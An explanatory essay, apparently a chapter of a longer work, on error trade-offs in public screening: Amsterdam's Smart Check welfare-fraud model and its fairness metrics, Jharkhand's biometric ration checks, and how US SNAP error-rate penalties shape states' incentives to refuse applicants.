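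If two groups have the same precision and the same recall but different values of p, their false positive rates can't be equal unless the model makes no mistakes.

In the Amsterdam figures, the base rate p is 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones, so p / (1 − p) is 0.89 for Dutch applicants and 1.48 for non-Dutch ones, which is 1.67 times as high. The non-Dutch false positive rate was 1.70 times the Dutch one, so the different base rates account for nearly all of the gap. The city could have made both precision and the false positive rate equal only by catching a much smaller share of the non-Dutch cases that deserved investigation. If its results for Dutch applicants had stayed the same, recall would have been 44% for them and about 27% for non-Dutch applicants.

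The conflict extends to other measures. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for scores without a cut-off. It also shows that calibrated scores cannot have the same average in two groups whose base rates differ. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarises later work showing that no two of equal flagging rates, equal error rates and calibration are compatible.

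The theorems rule out perfect equality on every measure, but a poor model can sometimes improve on several at once. Lighthouse therefore goes too far in concluding that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which many models were approximately fair by several supposedly incompatible measures, once the researchers tolerated small gaps.

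A compromise of this kind was arithmetically possible for Smart Check. Spreading the factor of 1.67 evenly over the three other quantities in the formula would leave each differing between the groups by a factor of about 1.19. The City of Amsterdam's data scientists had accepted ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 for the false positive rates of an earlier model for finding illegal holiday rentals. But that doesn't mean a model trained on the welfare data could have achieved this compromise.

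### What the city chose to equalise

The city decided to equalise the false positive share (wrong flags out of everyone in the group). It reasoned that unjustified investigations harm people, so they should be equally common in every group. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure focused too much on how efficient the model's predictions were and too little on the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

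openresearch.amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the city's guide for its own developers, contains a decision tree that leads to this choice. If an intervention can hurt people, developers should compare false positives, and the tree asks whom they are most worried about. If it is everyone in a group, they should equalise the false positive share. If it is the people who face the intervention, they should equalise the false discovery rate, and if it is the people who don't deserve it, the false positive rate. The holiday-rental team had chosen the false positive rate, because two residents with nothing to hide should be equally likely to get a visit. The same reasoning would apply to welfare applicants, so the same city, using the same tree, reached two different answers for two kinds of investigation.

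The difference matters to an applicant who has done nothing wrong. If the city had cut non-Dutch false positives from 177 per 1,000 to the Dutch level of 137, the two groups would have had the same false positive share. But non-Dutch people with nothing wrong in their applications would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for Dutch people. If the number of rightly flagged non-Dutch people had stayed the same, 28% of flags on that group would have been wrong, against 40% for Dutch people, doubling the gap in the false discovery rate.

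A group's false positive share can also fall without anyone being better off. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes this point about bail decisions, where the false positive rate falls if more low-risk people enter the figures, even if courts detain the same people. If another 1,000 non-Dutch residents sent in simple, correct applications and the model flagged none of them, the group's false positive share would halve to about 8.8%, but the same 177 people would face investigation.

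The measure also doesn't count missed cases. The first version of the model missed 56% of the Dutch applications that deserved investigation and 41% of the non-Dutch ones. Those Dutch applicants avoided an investigation, but according to the city they were more likely to run up debts that it would later collect. And because the measure only compares groups, it doesn't limit the total number of errors, so a model that wrongly flagged 30% of every group would pass.

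### Reweighting the training data

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

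The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

To correct the model, the city used reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. Suppose that in the training data 40% of Western applicants and 60% of non-Western applicants were worth investigating. A common method chooses weights that make the two groups look the same:

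| Training cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western, worth investigating | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |

In the weighted data, half of each group is worth investigating, so characteristics that merely correlate with nationality are less useful to the model. This helps to remove the original difference between the groups if it came from prejudiced labels, but if the difference was real, the new scores will be too low for one group and too high for the other.

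The city could instead have given each group its own cut-off, which, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, can make error rates equal. But two people with the same score could then have been treated differently because of their nationality, and the tax authority had already got into trouble for using citizenship in its childcare model. Reweighting, by contrast, used nationality only during training.

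After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share in the city's tests, as the city intended. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, as the arithmetic above would suggest. The city didn't try to correct other biases. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened. The city later confirmed that its bias analysis hadn't looked at whether applicants had children.

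Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned officials about this kind of problem. In a letter, he argued that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants as a whole while the model still discriminated against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Someone can always define a smaller group, and error rates are harder to measure for smaller groups.

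### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model to screen nearly 1,600 real applications. This time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be justified than theirs. The bias had also reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men.

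Chance may explain part of this. If the model had wrongly flagged 200 people among equal numbers of men and women, a 22% gap would mean about 110 women and 90 men. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. Lighthouse describes the gap between Dutch and immigrant applicants as substantial, so chance is a less likely explanation there.

The correction may also have been too strong for the applicants in the pilot. The city calculated the weights from past investigations, so they offset a difference between groups among people caseworkers had already picked as suspicious. Among ordinary applicants, that difference may have been smaller or absent, and the correction would then have pushed Western applicants' scores too high. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) warns that testing fairness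 on training and test data isn't enough, because base rates may differ among the people the model is later used on. A similar problem has appeared in hiring. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), Sariola and colleagues equalised base rates in hiring data and appeared to reach parity on the usual measures, but a check against audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

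The city couldn't compare the model's bias with the caseworkers' during the pilot because, according to Lighthouse, the model had fully replaced them. But in the Pulitzer Center's account, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse's audit was also limited because the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

### A cut-off for the wrong population

The increase in investigations is easier to explain. The model learned to recognize suspicious applications from training data in which more than half of the cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of real applicants.

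Precision depends heavily on how many applicants deserve investigation. In the table above, 60% of the flags on Dutch applicants were justified, in a group where nearly half deserved investigation. If only 70 in 1,000 did, a model with the same recall and false positive rate would rightly flag 31 people and wrongly flag 240, so only 11% of its flags would be justified.

Elkan's correction for a changed base rate, explained earlier, shows the effect on the cut-off. If half of the training cases were worth investigating, a score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27. With a real base rate of 7%, the corrected odds are about 0.096, a probability of roughly 9%. Under the cost rule, an agency that investigates at 9% treats a wrongful investigation as about a tenth as bad as a missed case, whereas at 56% it would treat a wrongful investigation as slightly worse. To investigate only at a real probability of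 56% or more, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94.

These figures are rough and probably exaggerate the problem, because the correct applications in the training data came from people whom caseworkers already suspected. An ordinary correct application would usually score lower. On the other hand, 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, and most of their investigations found nothing, so the real base rate may have been nearer 3%.

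Lighthouse concludes that the city could easily have fixed the excess of investigations by raising the cut-off. This might also have made the model's flags more reliable, since flags usually become less reliable further down a ranked list. If Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers and was right about as often, it would probably have been right more often if it had flagged the same number. The city could have tested this without investigating anyone else, because a higher cut-off only removes people from the flagged group, and it already knew the outcomes of those cases. The reversed bias was a separate problem that a higher cut-off might not have fixed.

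### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the council in November 2023 that the pilot was over. A few months later, he said it would have been very hard to justify a system whose pilot had shown enormous bias. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, however, the pilot had positive results on the chosen measures and ended because of the city council's concerns. Those results may date from before the pilot. According to the city's register entry, which describes the pilot as still under way, the model was also more accurate and treated groups more equally than staff did.

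The strongest objections had come from the people the system would screen. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients and advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to cut the number of variables and drop age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, saying that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and that using an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Such a low fraud rate makes many false positives likely, whether an algorithm or a caseworker does the screening, and caseworkers were already screening every application. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that the existing system discriminated too, and added that the council had always said so.

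The city went ahead anyway, with approval from its own privacy bodies and the consulting firm Deloitte. Its elected councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, objected that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. Choosing whom to protect from wrongful investigation is a political decision, but officials had already chosen a measure, adjusted the model to it and set a cut-off before the councillors heard of the pilot. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker and some colleagues thought the city could have spent the money on staff to talk to people in person.

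Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing but accepted that the city couldn't be certain the system wasn't discriminating. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that ending the pilot meant going back to caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch people. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

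Their point about caseworkers is fair, but the city also wanted to investigate fewer people, and in the pilot the caseworkers did that better than the model. Dutch public bodies now have a 65-page guide to fair profiling that covers both questions. The research organisation TNO helped to write the guide, and in TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), its scientist Cor Veenman argues that an unbiased algorithm that achieves nothing has also failed. Bodaar has ruled out using AI on welfare applicants again.

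De Zwart proposed that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A false positive would then mean sending a letter to somebody who didn't qualify, so the city could use a low cut-off without doing much harm.

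## Fingerprint checks for food rations in Jharkhand, India: an experiment that measured both errors

Researchers in Jharkhand, a state in eastern India, had a comparison group, which Amsterdam lacked when it tried Smart Check on live applications. When the state government began to require fingerprint checks for subsidised food in 2016, the economists Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar worked with it to randomise which areas started first. They reported the results in a 2020 working paper and then in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (*Review of Economics and Statistics*, 2025). *Identity Verification Standards* measured both the grain that disappeared and the grain that reached people, so it shows the effects of each error.

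### How rations leak

India's Public Distribution System sells cheap grain to about 800 million people through local ration shops. Low-income households are entitled to five kilos per person per month. Before the reforms, the state sent each shop enough grain for every ration card registered there, and the shopkeeper, or dealer, recorded sales in a handwritten ledger. If customers did not receive all of the grain, the dealer could sell the rest on the open market.

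Leakage is the share of grain that never reaches cardholders. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a critique of the trial, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi put Jharkhand's leakage at 80–85% in the early 2000s and about 20% by early 2017 in areas that did not yet have the checks. They attribute the fall to reforms such as computerised records and better public knowledge of entitlements. Most of the remaining leakage came from dealers who gave customers less than their full ration, a practice known as *katauti*, or who gave them nothing and recorded a sale anyway.

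The new checks used Aadhaar, India's 12-digit identity number, which the government ties to a person's fingerprints, irises and photograph. A household first had to link an Aadhaar number to its ration card. At the shop, someone from the household put a finger on a device, which compared the print with a central record. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar distinguish identity fraud, which such a check can stop, from quantity fraud, which it can't, in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (2022). A fingerprint can show that a customer is real, but the dealer can still hand over four kilos and record five. The check also can't correct a mistake about whether a household is poor enough to have a card.

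Here, a false positive is an entitled person who goes without grain because the system doesn't accept their identity. A false negative is grain that goes to a dealer or to anyone else not entitled to it. These correspond to what the working paper calls Type I errors (wrongful exclusion) and Type II errors (wrongful inclusion, including corruption). Engineers who build fingerprint systems often use "false positive" for a match with the wrong person, which would be a false negative here.

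The trial tested a stricter standard of proof by replacing a physical ration card with a linked number and a matching fingerprint. It didn't vary the fingerprint software's cut-off for how similar two prints must be. A stricter standard does not always reduce one error while increasing the other. If the device rejected a genuine customer while the state kept sending that customer's grain, the dealer could keep it, so a single refusal could both deny food to someone entitled to it and give grain to someone who wasn't.

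### What the randomised trial found

The state government randomised the order in which 132 sub-districts, called blocks, received the fingerprint devices. According to the AEA RCT Registry, the treatment group had 87 blocks and the control group 45, and the final sample had 3,960 households. The sample represented 15.1 million people in 3.3 million households across 17 of the state's 24 districts. The treatment blocks had the devices for about nine months before the control blocks got them in May 2017. The researchers surveyed households about the grain they received and compared their answers with government records of grain sent to the shops.

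The fingerprint checks did not reduce leakage. They also made collecting rations harder, mainly because people more often went to the shop and came home with nothing. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a reply by Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar to their critics, puts the rise in exclusion at 2.4%. The rise was concentrated among households that had not linked an Aadhaar number when the checks began. The working paper found that this group's benefits fell by 10%.

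If 2.4% of everyone in the study area lost their rations, that would be about 360,000 people. Catching fake cards could bring only a small gain, since Drèze and colleagues read the trial's data as showing that at most 3% of cards were fake. Out of 1,000 cards, a check that caught every fake would have exposed up to 30 and shut out about 24 genuine households. Leakage didn't fall, so at this stage the reform could pass the cost rule only if a genuine recipient's loss was given no weight.

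The two sides agree on these findings. An earlier survey of 890 households by Drèze and others had also found what they called "pain without gain". Drèze and colleagues object that the study doesn't report leakage before the trial, so readers can't check that the two groups started out equal. Random assignment of 132 blocks makes a large initial difference unlikely.

The researchers expected no fall in leakage at this stage, because the government was still sending shops the full amount of grain. Dealers seem to have expected trouble later. Those in control areas thought the future bribe for a ration-shop licence would be 81,200 rupees, while those in treatment areas expected 58,400 rupees less, a 72% difference.

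### Cutting the shops' allocations

In July 2017, the government began to use the devices' sales records to decide how much grain to send, a reform called reconciliation. If a shop's records showed 20 kilos of uncollected grain, the government deducted 20 kilos from the shop's next delivery. By then, the average shop in the treatment areas had about 7,700 kilos of undistributed grain on its records, roughly a month's supply. The government expected dealers to distribute this grain before they received more. Many had already sold some or all of it, so their customers received less than their full rations.

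The government launched reconciliation everywhere at once, so this part of the study was not randomised, and the researchers compared the months before and after the start. To check whether something else had changed that month, they also looked at sugar, salt and kerosene, which the reform did not cover. Deliveries and leakage of grain fell sharply in July, but those of the other three goods did not. The falls were also larger in the original treatment areas, where shops had been building up recorded stocks for 11 months instead of two. This is strong evidence that reconciliation caused the fall, but it did not come from the randomised trial, and the researchers accepted that their popular articles should have said so.

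In their reply, the researchers split the reduction in deliveries into less leakage and less grain for recipients. The split shows where each rupee of savings came from (a rupee is 100 paise):

| For each rupee the government saved | First month | All four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Came from reduced leakage | 66 paise | 51 paise |
| Came from recipients' rations | 34 paise | 49 paise |
| Leakage prevented per rupee recipients lost | 1.94 rupees | 1.04 rupees |
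| Break-even weight on recipients' losses | 2.9 | 2.0 |

The last row leaves out harm to dealers and shows how many times worse it must be to take a rupee's worth of grain from a recipient than to spend a rupee of public money for the reform to do more harm than good. In the first month that weight is 1 / 0.34, or about 2.9. This is generous to the government because it counts grain withheld from entitled people as a saving. If only reduced leakage counts as a gain, the weight falls to 1.94 for the first month and 1.04 on the four-month figures, as the row above shows. At 1.04, reconciliation was barely worthwhile even if a poor household's food was worth no more than the same sum in the treasury. These calculations leave out wasted trips and the effects of hunger.

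The researchers prefer the first-month split as a guide to the longer run because the government followed its own rules more closely then. In later months it granted exemptions under pressure, and many dealers' records showed physically impossible negative stocks. Drèze and colleagues point out that in the first month 1.6 million more people than usual, 13% of beneficiaries, received no rations. An average split also doesn't show how unevenly the loss fell, which matters because a family that receives no grain for a month is much worse off than ten families that each lose a tenth of theirs.

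### Whether the gain could have lasted

Dealers and customers complained, and the government withdrew reconciliation within four months. It reintroduced the policy in August 2018, after the study ended. The published paper concludes that corruption fell, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations at some point during the reforms.

Drèze and colleagues call the fall in leakage a temporary recovery of past leakage. Some dealers handed out grain they had been holding back, which reduced the gap between deliveries and rations in those months. They could do this only once, so the exchange rates in the table may not last. The treasury did save money, but part of the savings came from old stocks, and nobody measured how much dealers stole under a settled system.

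Muralidharan and colleagues argue that the harm came mainly from charging dealers for stock recorded over as many as 11 past months. They could estimate what would have happened if every shop had started from zero because the trial had randomly given shops different recorded stocks. In that estimate, leakage still falls, though by less, and recipients suffer no significant loss. Drèze and colleagues consider this very speculative. Random assignment supports the claim that larger recorded stocks caused larger cuts, but the estimate extends that pattern to shops with no backlog, and even the control areas had two months of records. The estimate also rests on four months of observation. With more time, dealers might learn to demand a fingerprint for a full ration and hand over less, as Drèze and colleagues saw some dealers do in 2017.

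Reconciliation could also remove an informal safeguard. Drèze and colleagues give the example of Olasi, a widow whose fingerprints don't scan. Before the reform, her dealer could give her rice anyway, because the state replaced it. Afterwards, every kilo he gave her without a matching print would come out of his next delivery. In their last comment in the exchange, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) said the researchers had offered no clear solution to such exclusion.

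### The case for the checks

Jharkhand wanted to save money and remove "ghost" cards, which were registered to people who did not exist. Muralidharan and colleagues cite a study of another programme, subsidised cooking gas, in which tying payments to verified identities reduced black-market diversion by 15 to 19%, mainly by stopping fake accounts. Online identity checks could also let migrant workers collect rations far from home, because a shop can see whether someone has already collected their rations elsewhere.

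The researchers' study in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, is the best argument that leakage can fall without more exclusion. The state used biometric smartcards to pay pensions and wages from a public work scheme. Leakage fell significantly and recipients' experience improved. When a scan failed, staff could take a fingerprint on paper or ask a trusted local official to confirm the payment. Jharkhand had no such override in practice. Its official fallback was a one-time password sent by phone, but few recipients had a stable number correctly linked to Aadhaar.

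Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two states to their goals, which were to improve the service in Andhra Pradesh and to save money in Jharkhand. The researchers found no sign that the checks did more harm where internet connections were worse. Both sides agree that reconciliation needs complete sales records but doesn't need a live fingerprint match. Drèze and colleagues would use smartcards instead. *Aadhaar that doesn't exclude*, published by Ideas for India, describes another proposal, which Madhya Pradesh designed but dropped just before the launch. It would have checked each household once a year instead of every month and given it bar-coded coupons to use in the shops.

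### Cancelled cards and hunger

The state's worst false positives came from a cruder rule than the fingerprint match. In March 2017, Jharkhand's chief secretary announced that ration cards without a linked Aadhaar number would become void on 5 April. The government later listed the cancellation of "fake" cards among its achievements and gave totals ranging from 300,000 to 1.16 million. If the seven districts outside the study were about as large as the others, the state had some 4.7 million cards, of which at most 3%, or about 140,000, were fake. So even if officials caught every fake and cancelled only 300,000 cards, more than half of them belonged to real households. If officials cancelled 1.16 million, nearly nine in ten did. In the trial data, unlinked cards tended to belong to poorer, less educated and lower-caste families.

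Drèze and colleagues report that the state didn't inform these families, let alone explain the reason. One of them was the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old who, in their account, died of prolonged hunger on 28 September 2017. The Wire describes a former brick-kiln labourer, Kaleswar, who quit work after an injury and lost his rations in 2016 because his number was not linked. The trial could not measure how many people went hungry or died because of the checks, but these cases show that the same missing ration can be an inconvenience to one household and a disaster to another.

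Some figures on exclusion look much worse than the trial's. Scroll.in reported an analysis of government data by Jean Drèze, which found that cardholders in Ranchi district received only 49% of their entitlement after the checks became compulsory. Without a comparison group, that figure can't separate the effect of the checks from leakage that already existed. But the trial's average is a poor guide to what happens to people whose fingerprints fail every month, such as the 88-year-old farmer in The Wire's *Digital exclusion* whom the device rejected several times. Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* notes that manual work wears down fingerprints, yet the authorities publish no breakdown of failures by group.

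### What has changed since

In 2018, India's Supreme Court allowed the government to require Aadhaar for welfare benefits, with an exception for children. It also acknowledged that some people would be wrongly excluded and that fallbacks were important. The checks have since become nearly universal. In 2026, the central government said that 99.7% of ration cards were linked to Aadhaar and 99.8% of ration shops had devices for the checks (Kashmir Life, *Centre Says 99.7 Per Cent PDS Ration Cards Aadhaar-Linked*). A state can raise the linked share by cancelling unlinked cards as well as by helping people link them, though the government presents the figures as progress. The figures also don't show how often a genuine customer fails the check.

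Newer devices offer other ways to prove identity. Punjabi Jagran's *ਆਧਾਰ ਕਾਰਡ ਬਣਵਾਉਣ ਤੋਂ ਬਾਅਦ* (2026) reports iris scanners in all 471 ration shops of one district, meant for elderly people and labourers whose fingerprints fail. But people who have had a lens implanted since they enrolled, many of whom are probably elderly, must update their record first. Patrika's *चेहरा दिखाइए, पहचान कराइए* (2026) reports that the national identity authority launched face authentication for rations in October 2026.

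A second method reduces exclusion if it can replace a failed check, but increases it if customers must pass both. Suppose fingerprints and face scans each fail for 5% of genuine customers, independently of each other. If either one is enough, 0.25% are turned away, but if the shop requires both, 9.75% are. The real benefit of a choice would be smaller, because some people are likely to fail both. Kashmir Life's *Face Authentication Not Mandatory for Ration Collection in Jammu Kashmir, Govt Clarifies* reported that officials in Jammu and Kashmir, in the far north, had to explain that face scans were optional after cardholders took them to be compulsory.

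People can also lose their rations by missing a periodic identity check. Star of Mysore's *Ration card e-KYC* (2026) describes people in Mysuru, in the south, queuing from seven in the morning to verify their identity before a 30 September deadline. Migrants from the eastern state of Bihar can now do this by face scan on a phone instead of travelling home, according to Jagran's *परदेश में रहने वालों के लिए राहत*. Those without a smartphone still have to make the journey.

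The government has extended biometric checks to other subsidies while allowing more exceptions in some schemes. Since 1 October 2026, people have needed a biometric check to buy subsidised cooking gas (Burt, 2026, *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory*). Two weeks later, the social justice ministry issued a notification that lets people use other documents when Aadhaar or the biometric check fails (Patrika, 2026, *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ*). The notification applies to that ministry's schemes, and food rations come under a different ministry.

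## US food assistance: which errors cost a state money

In Jharkhand, the state government decided how much proof of identity a family needed to collect its rations. In the United States, Congress influences how much proof states demand for food benefits by charging them for some mistakes and not for others. The programme is the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps). Corinth (2026), in *Paying for Payment Errors*, a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, reports that it paid $95.8 billion to 42.4 million people in fiscal year 2025. (A federal fiscal year runs from October to September and takes the name of the year in which it ends.)

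### What Washington and the states each do

Federal law sets the eligibility rules and benefit levels, and the federal government has always paid the full cost of the benefits. Fifty-three agencies run the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) and Related Nutrition Programs in P.L. 119-21*, and until recently they paid half the running costs.

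Agencies check what applicants tell them against federal and state databases, documents, and people such as doctors and employers (No Kid Hungry, *SNAP Payment Error Rate*, 2026). Computer systems then apply the rules and calculate the benefit. Many of these systems are decades old, and some states want to try AI tools that catch errors, which would need federal permission (Marketplace, *New farm bill would give states more time to fix SNAP errors*, 2026). State agencies separately pursue recipients who commit fraud, and a federal agency pursues shops that do (Congressional Research Service, *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*, 2018). Some agencies may also buy scoring tools such as Fraud Detect, but for most applicants the threshold that matters is how much proof the agency requires before it pays.

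An overpayment is a false negative, and a wrongful refusal or closure is a false positive. An underpayment is a partial false positive, because the household gets only part of what it is owed.

### How federal reviewers count mistakes

Each month, every state draws a random sample of households that receive SNAP. Reviewers interview them, verify their circumstances and work out what each should have received. States review about 50,000 cases a year, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) re-reviews about half of them, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Quality Control*. If the federal reviewers find more error than the state did in the same cases, USDA raises the state's error rate.

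The payment error rate is the sum of all overpayments and underpayments divided by the benefits paid. Differences of up to $58 a month don't count in fiscal 2026, but any payment to an ineligible household counts in full. If a family should have got $300 and the state paid either $400 or $200, the error is $100.

States draw a second sample from households that they refused, suspended or cut off. This produces the case and procedural error rate.

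| | Payment error rate | Case and procedural error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is in the sample | Households receiving benefits | Households refused, suspended or cut off |
| What counts as an error | Paying too much or too little | A wrong decision, a faulty or late notice, or a wrong procedure |
| Unit | Share of benefit dollars | Share of cases |
| Latest national rate | 10.62% (fiscal 2025) | 43.81% (fiscal 2024) |
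| Financial penalty for a high rate | Yes | No |

The second rate counts procedural errors as well as wrong decisions. In fiscal 2023, the national rate was 44.5%, but the decision itself was wrong in only 17% of cases, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. Many of the other errors were unclear letters or missed deadlines. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, therefore misreads the rate when it takes a figure above 50% to mean that a state wrongly turned away more than half of the eligible people. Still, wrong decisions in about one case in six are a lot when people lose food money as a result.

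The rate also leaves out some people. FRAC points out that if an applicant can't reach a caseworker for the required interview, the state records a proper denial for failing to complete it.

### Which rate costs money

*Determination of State agency program performance*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes a state liable for a penalty if there is a 95% statistical probability that, for at least the second year in a row, its payment error rate was more than 105% of the national average. The state then owes 10% of its total benefits multiplied by the gap between its rate and 6%. A state with a 14% error rate and $1 billion in benefits would owe $8 million. USDA can let the state spend up to half of the penalty on improving its administration.

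USDA also calculates and announces an error rate for refusals and closures, but the rule does not make states pay for a high one. A state with errors in 1% or more of these cases has to include them in a corrective action plan. USDA used to pay bonuses for low rates, but Congress abolished them in the 2018 farm bill. A state therefore risked a fine for wrongly paying an ineligible family but not for wrongly refusing an eligible one. Connecticut's listed goals for the payment error rate are to stay under 6% to avoid a corrective plan, to stay under the national average to avoid sanctions, and to pay households the right amount on time.

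### What the payment error rate contains

USDA (2026) announced in June that the national SNAP payment error rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, with improper payments totaling $10.1 billion. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*, split that rate into 9.28% overpaid and 1.33% underpaid. They work for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that wants Congress to repeal the new cost rules. State error rates ranged from 2.47% in South Dakota to 23.15% in Alaska.

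Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins called the figures proof that state accountability was "severely lacking". USDA says that SNAP error rates are not fraud rates and that the errors are largely unintentional, as when an agency miscalculates a family's expenses or someone forgets to report a change in income. Most overpayments went to families who qualified for SNAP but got too much, and in fiscal 2023 state agencies caused more than half of the dollars overpaid.

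### The 2025 cost-sharing law

In July 2025, Congress passed *Public Law 119–21* (2025), the budget law also known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It requires states to pay part of the cost of benefits for the first time, starting in fiscal 2028, which begins on 1 October 2027. Each state's payment error rate will determine how much it pays. The bill estimates in the table are from Bergh and Rosenbaum.

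| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | States in this band (fiscal 2025 rates) | Example, with estimated bill for fiscal 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 6% | 0% | 9 | South Dakota (2.47%): nothing |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% | 6 | New Jersey (6.86%): $100 million |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% | 16 | Texas (9.34%): $725 million |
| 10% to under 13.33% | 15% | 13 | California (10.93%): $1.9 billion |
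| 13.33% or more | 0% at first, then 15% | 6, plus Washington, DC | Alaska (23.15%): nothing yet |

For fiscal 2028, a state can choose its 2025 or its 2026 rate. After that, the rate from three years earlier applies. The last row is a temporary exception, reportedly added to win the votes of Alaska's senators. A state at or above 13.33% in 2025 pays nothing until fiscal 2029, and one at or above it in 2026 pays nothing until fiscal 2030. New York's 2025 rate was 13.18%, which gives it an estimated bill of $1.15 billion. It would have owed nothing in fiscal 2028 if its rate had been 0.16 points higher.

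Arizona shows how large the change is. Its 2025 error rate was 10.80%, so its share is 15%, or $293 million of the roughly $1.95 billion in benefits it issued that year. Under the old formula, Arizona would have owed nothing, because its rate was below 105% of the national average. Even if it had been liable, the fine would have been about $9 million (10% of $1.95 billion times 4.8%). Corinth calculates that Arizona would save about $0.6 billion over two years if it got its 2026 rate under 6%, the target the state has set itself.

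Colorado's payment error rate rose from 9.97% in 2024 to 10.09% in 2025, which moved the state up a band and added about $70 million to its estimated bill. The increase could easily be due to chance. The average agency reviews about 940 cases a year. If one household in five had an error worth half the average benefit, chance alone would move the measured rate by about 0.65 percentage points in a typical year, about five times Colorado's change. The old rule required statistical certainty before a state paid anything, while the new bands use the measured rate with no allowance for sampling error. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) finds that states' costs will fluctuate considerably from year to year for this reason.

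### How refusing people lowers the rate

A household that the state wrongly refuses receives no benefits, so it can't count as a payment error. Suppose a state pays $300 a month to each of 1,000 households. Of these, 850 have clear paperwork, though 34 of them are ineligible. The other 150 have irregular work or complicated living arrangements, and 60 of them are ineligible. The state can't tell which 60, so it demands more documents from all 150, and none of them can produce the documents.

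| | Before | After closing the doubtful cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ineligible households paid (false negatives) | 94 | 34 |
| Eligible households cut off (false positives) | 0 | 90 |
| Benefits paid each month | $300,000 | $255,000 |
| Payment error rate | 9.4% | 4.0% |
| State's share of benefits | 10% | 0% |
| State's monthly bill | $30,000 | $0 |

The check raised the state's mistakes from 94 to 124 but cut its bill to zero. The 90 families lost a combined $27,000 a month. In practice, a check this crude would also raise the other error rate, but that costs the state nothing.

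By Corinth's formula, enrolling a household lowers a state's error rate only if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. If the only doubt is whether a household is eligible, a state that cared solely about its rate would refuse any household whose chance of being ineligible was above that rate. For Arizona that would be 10.8%. By the cost rule, 0.108 / 0.892 is about 0.12, so the state would be treating a wrongful refusal as about an eighth as bad as a wrong payment. At a rate of 5.9% the weight falls to about a sixteenth, so a state with a lower error rate would have a stricter threshold. Congress made states pay for one kind of error and left them to find their own way of avoiding it, whereas Poland's ministry chose the size of its groups.

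The incentive doesn't always favour refusing people. As Corinth points out, a state can also lower its error rate by enrolling people who clearly qualify, especially those due large benefits, but this is a slow way to reach a lower band. The state in the example would need about 570 more error-free households to get under 6%, which would increase its caseload by more than half. From fiscal 2028, states that must pay a share of benefits will also save money on every household they don't enrol, whether or not its benefit would have been accurate.

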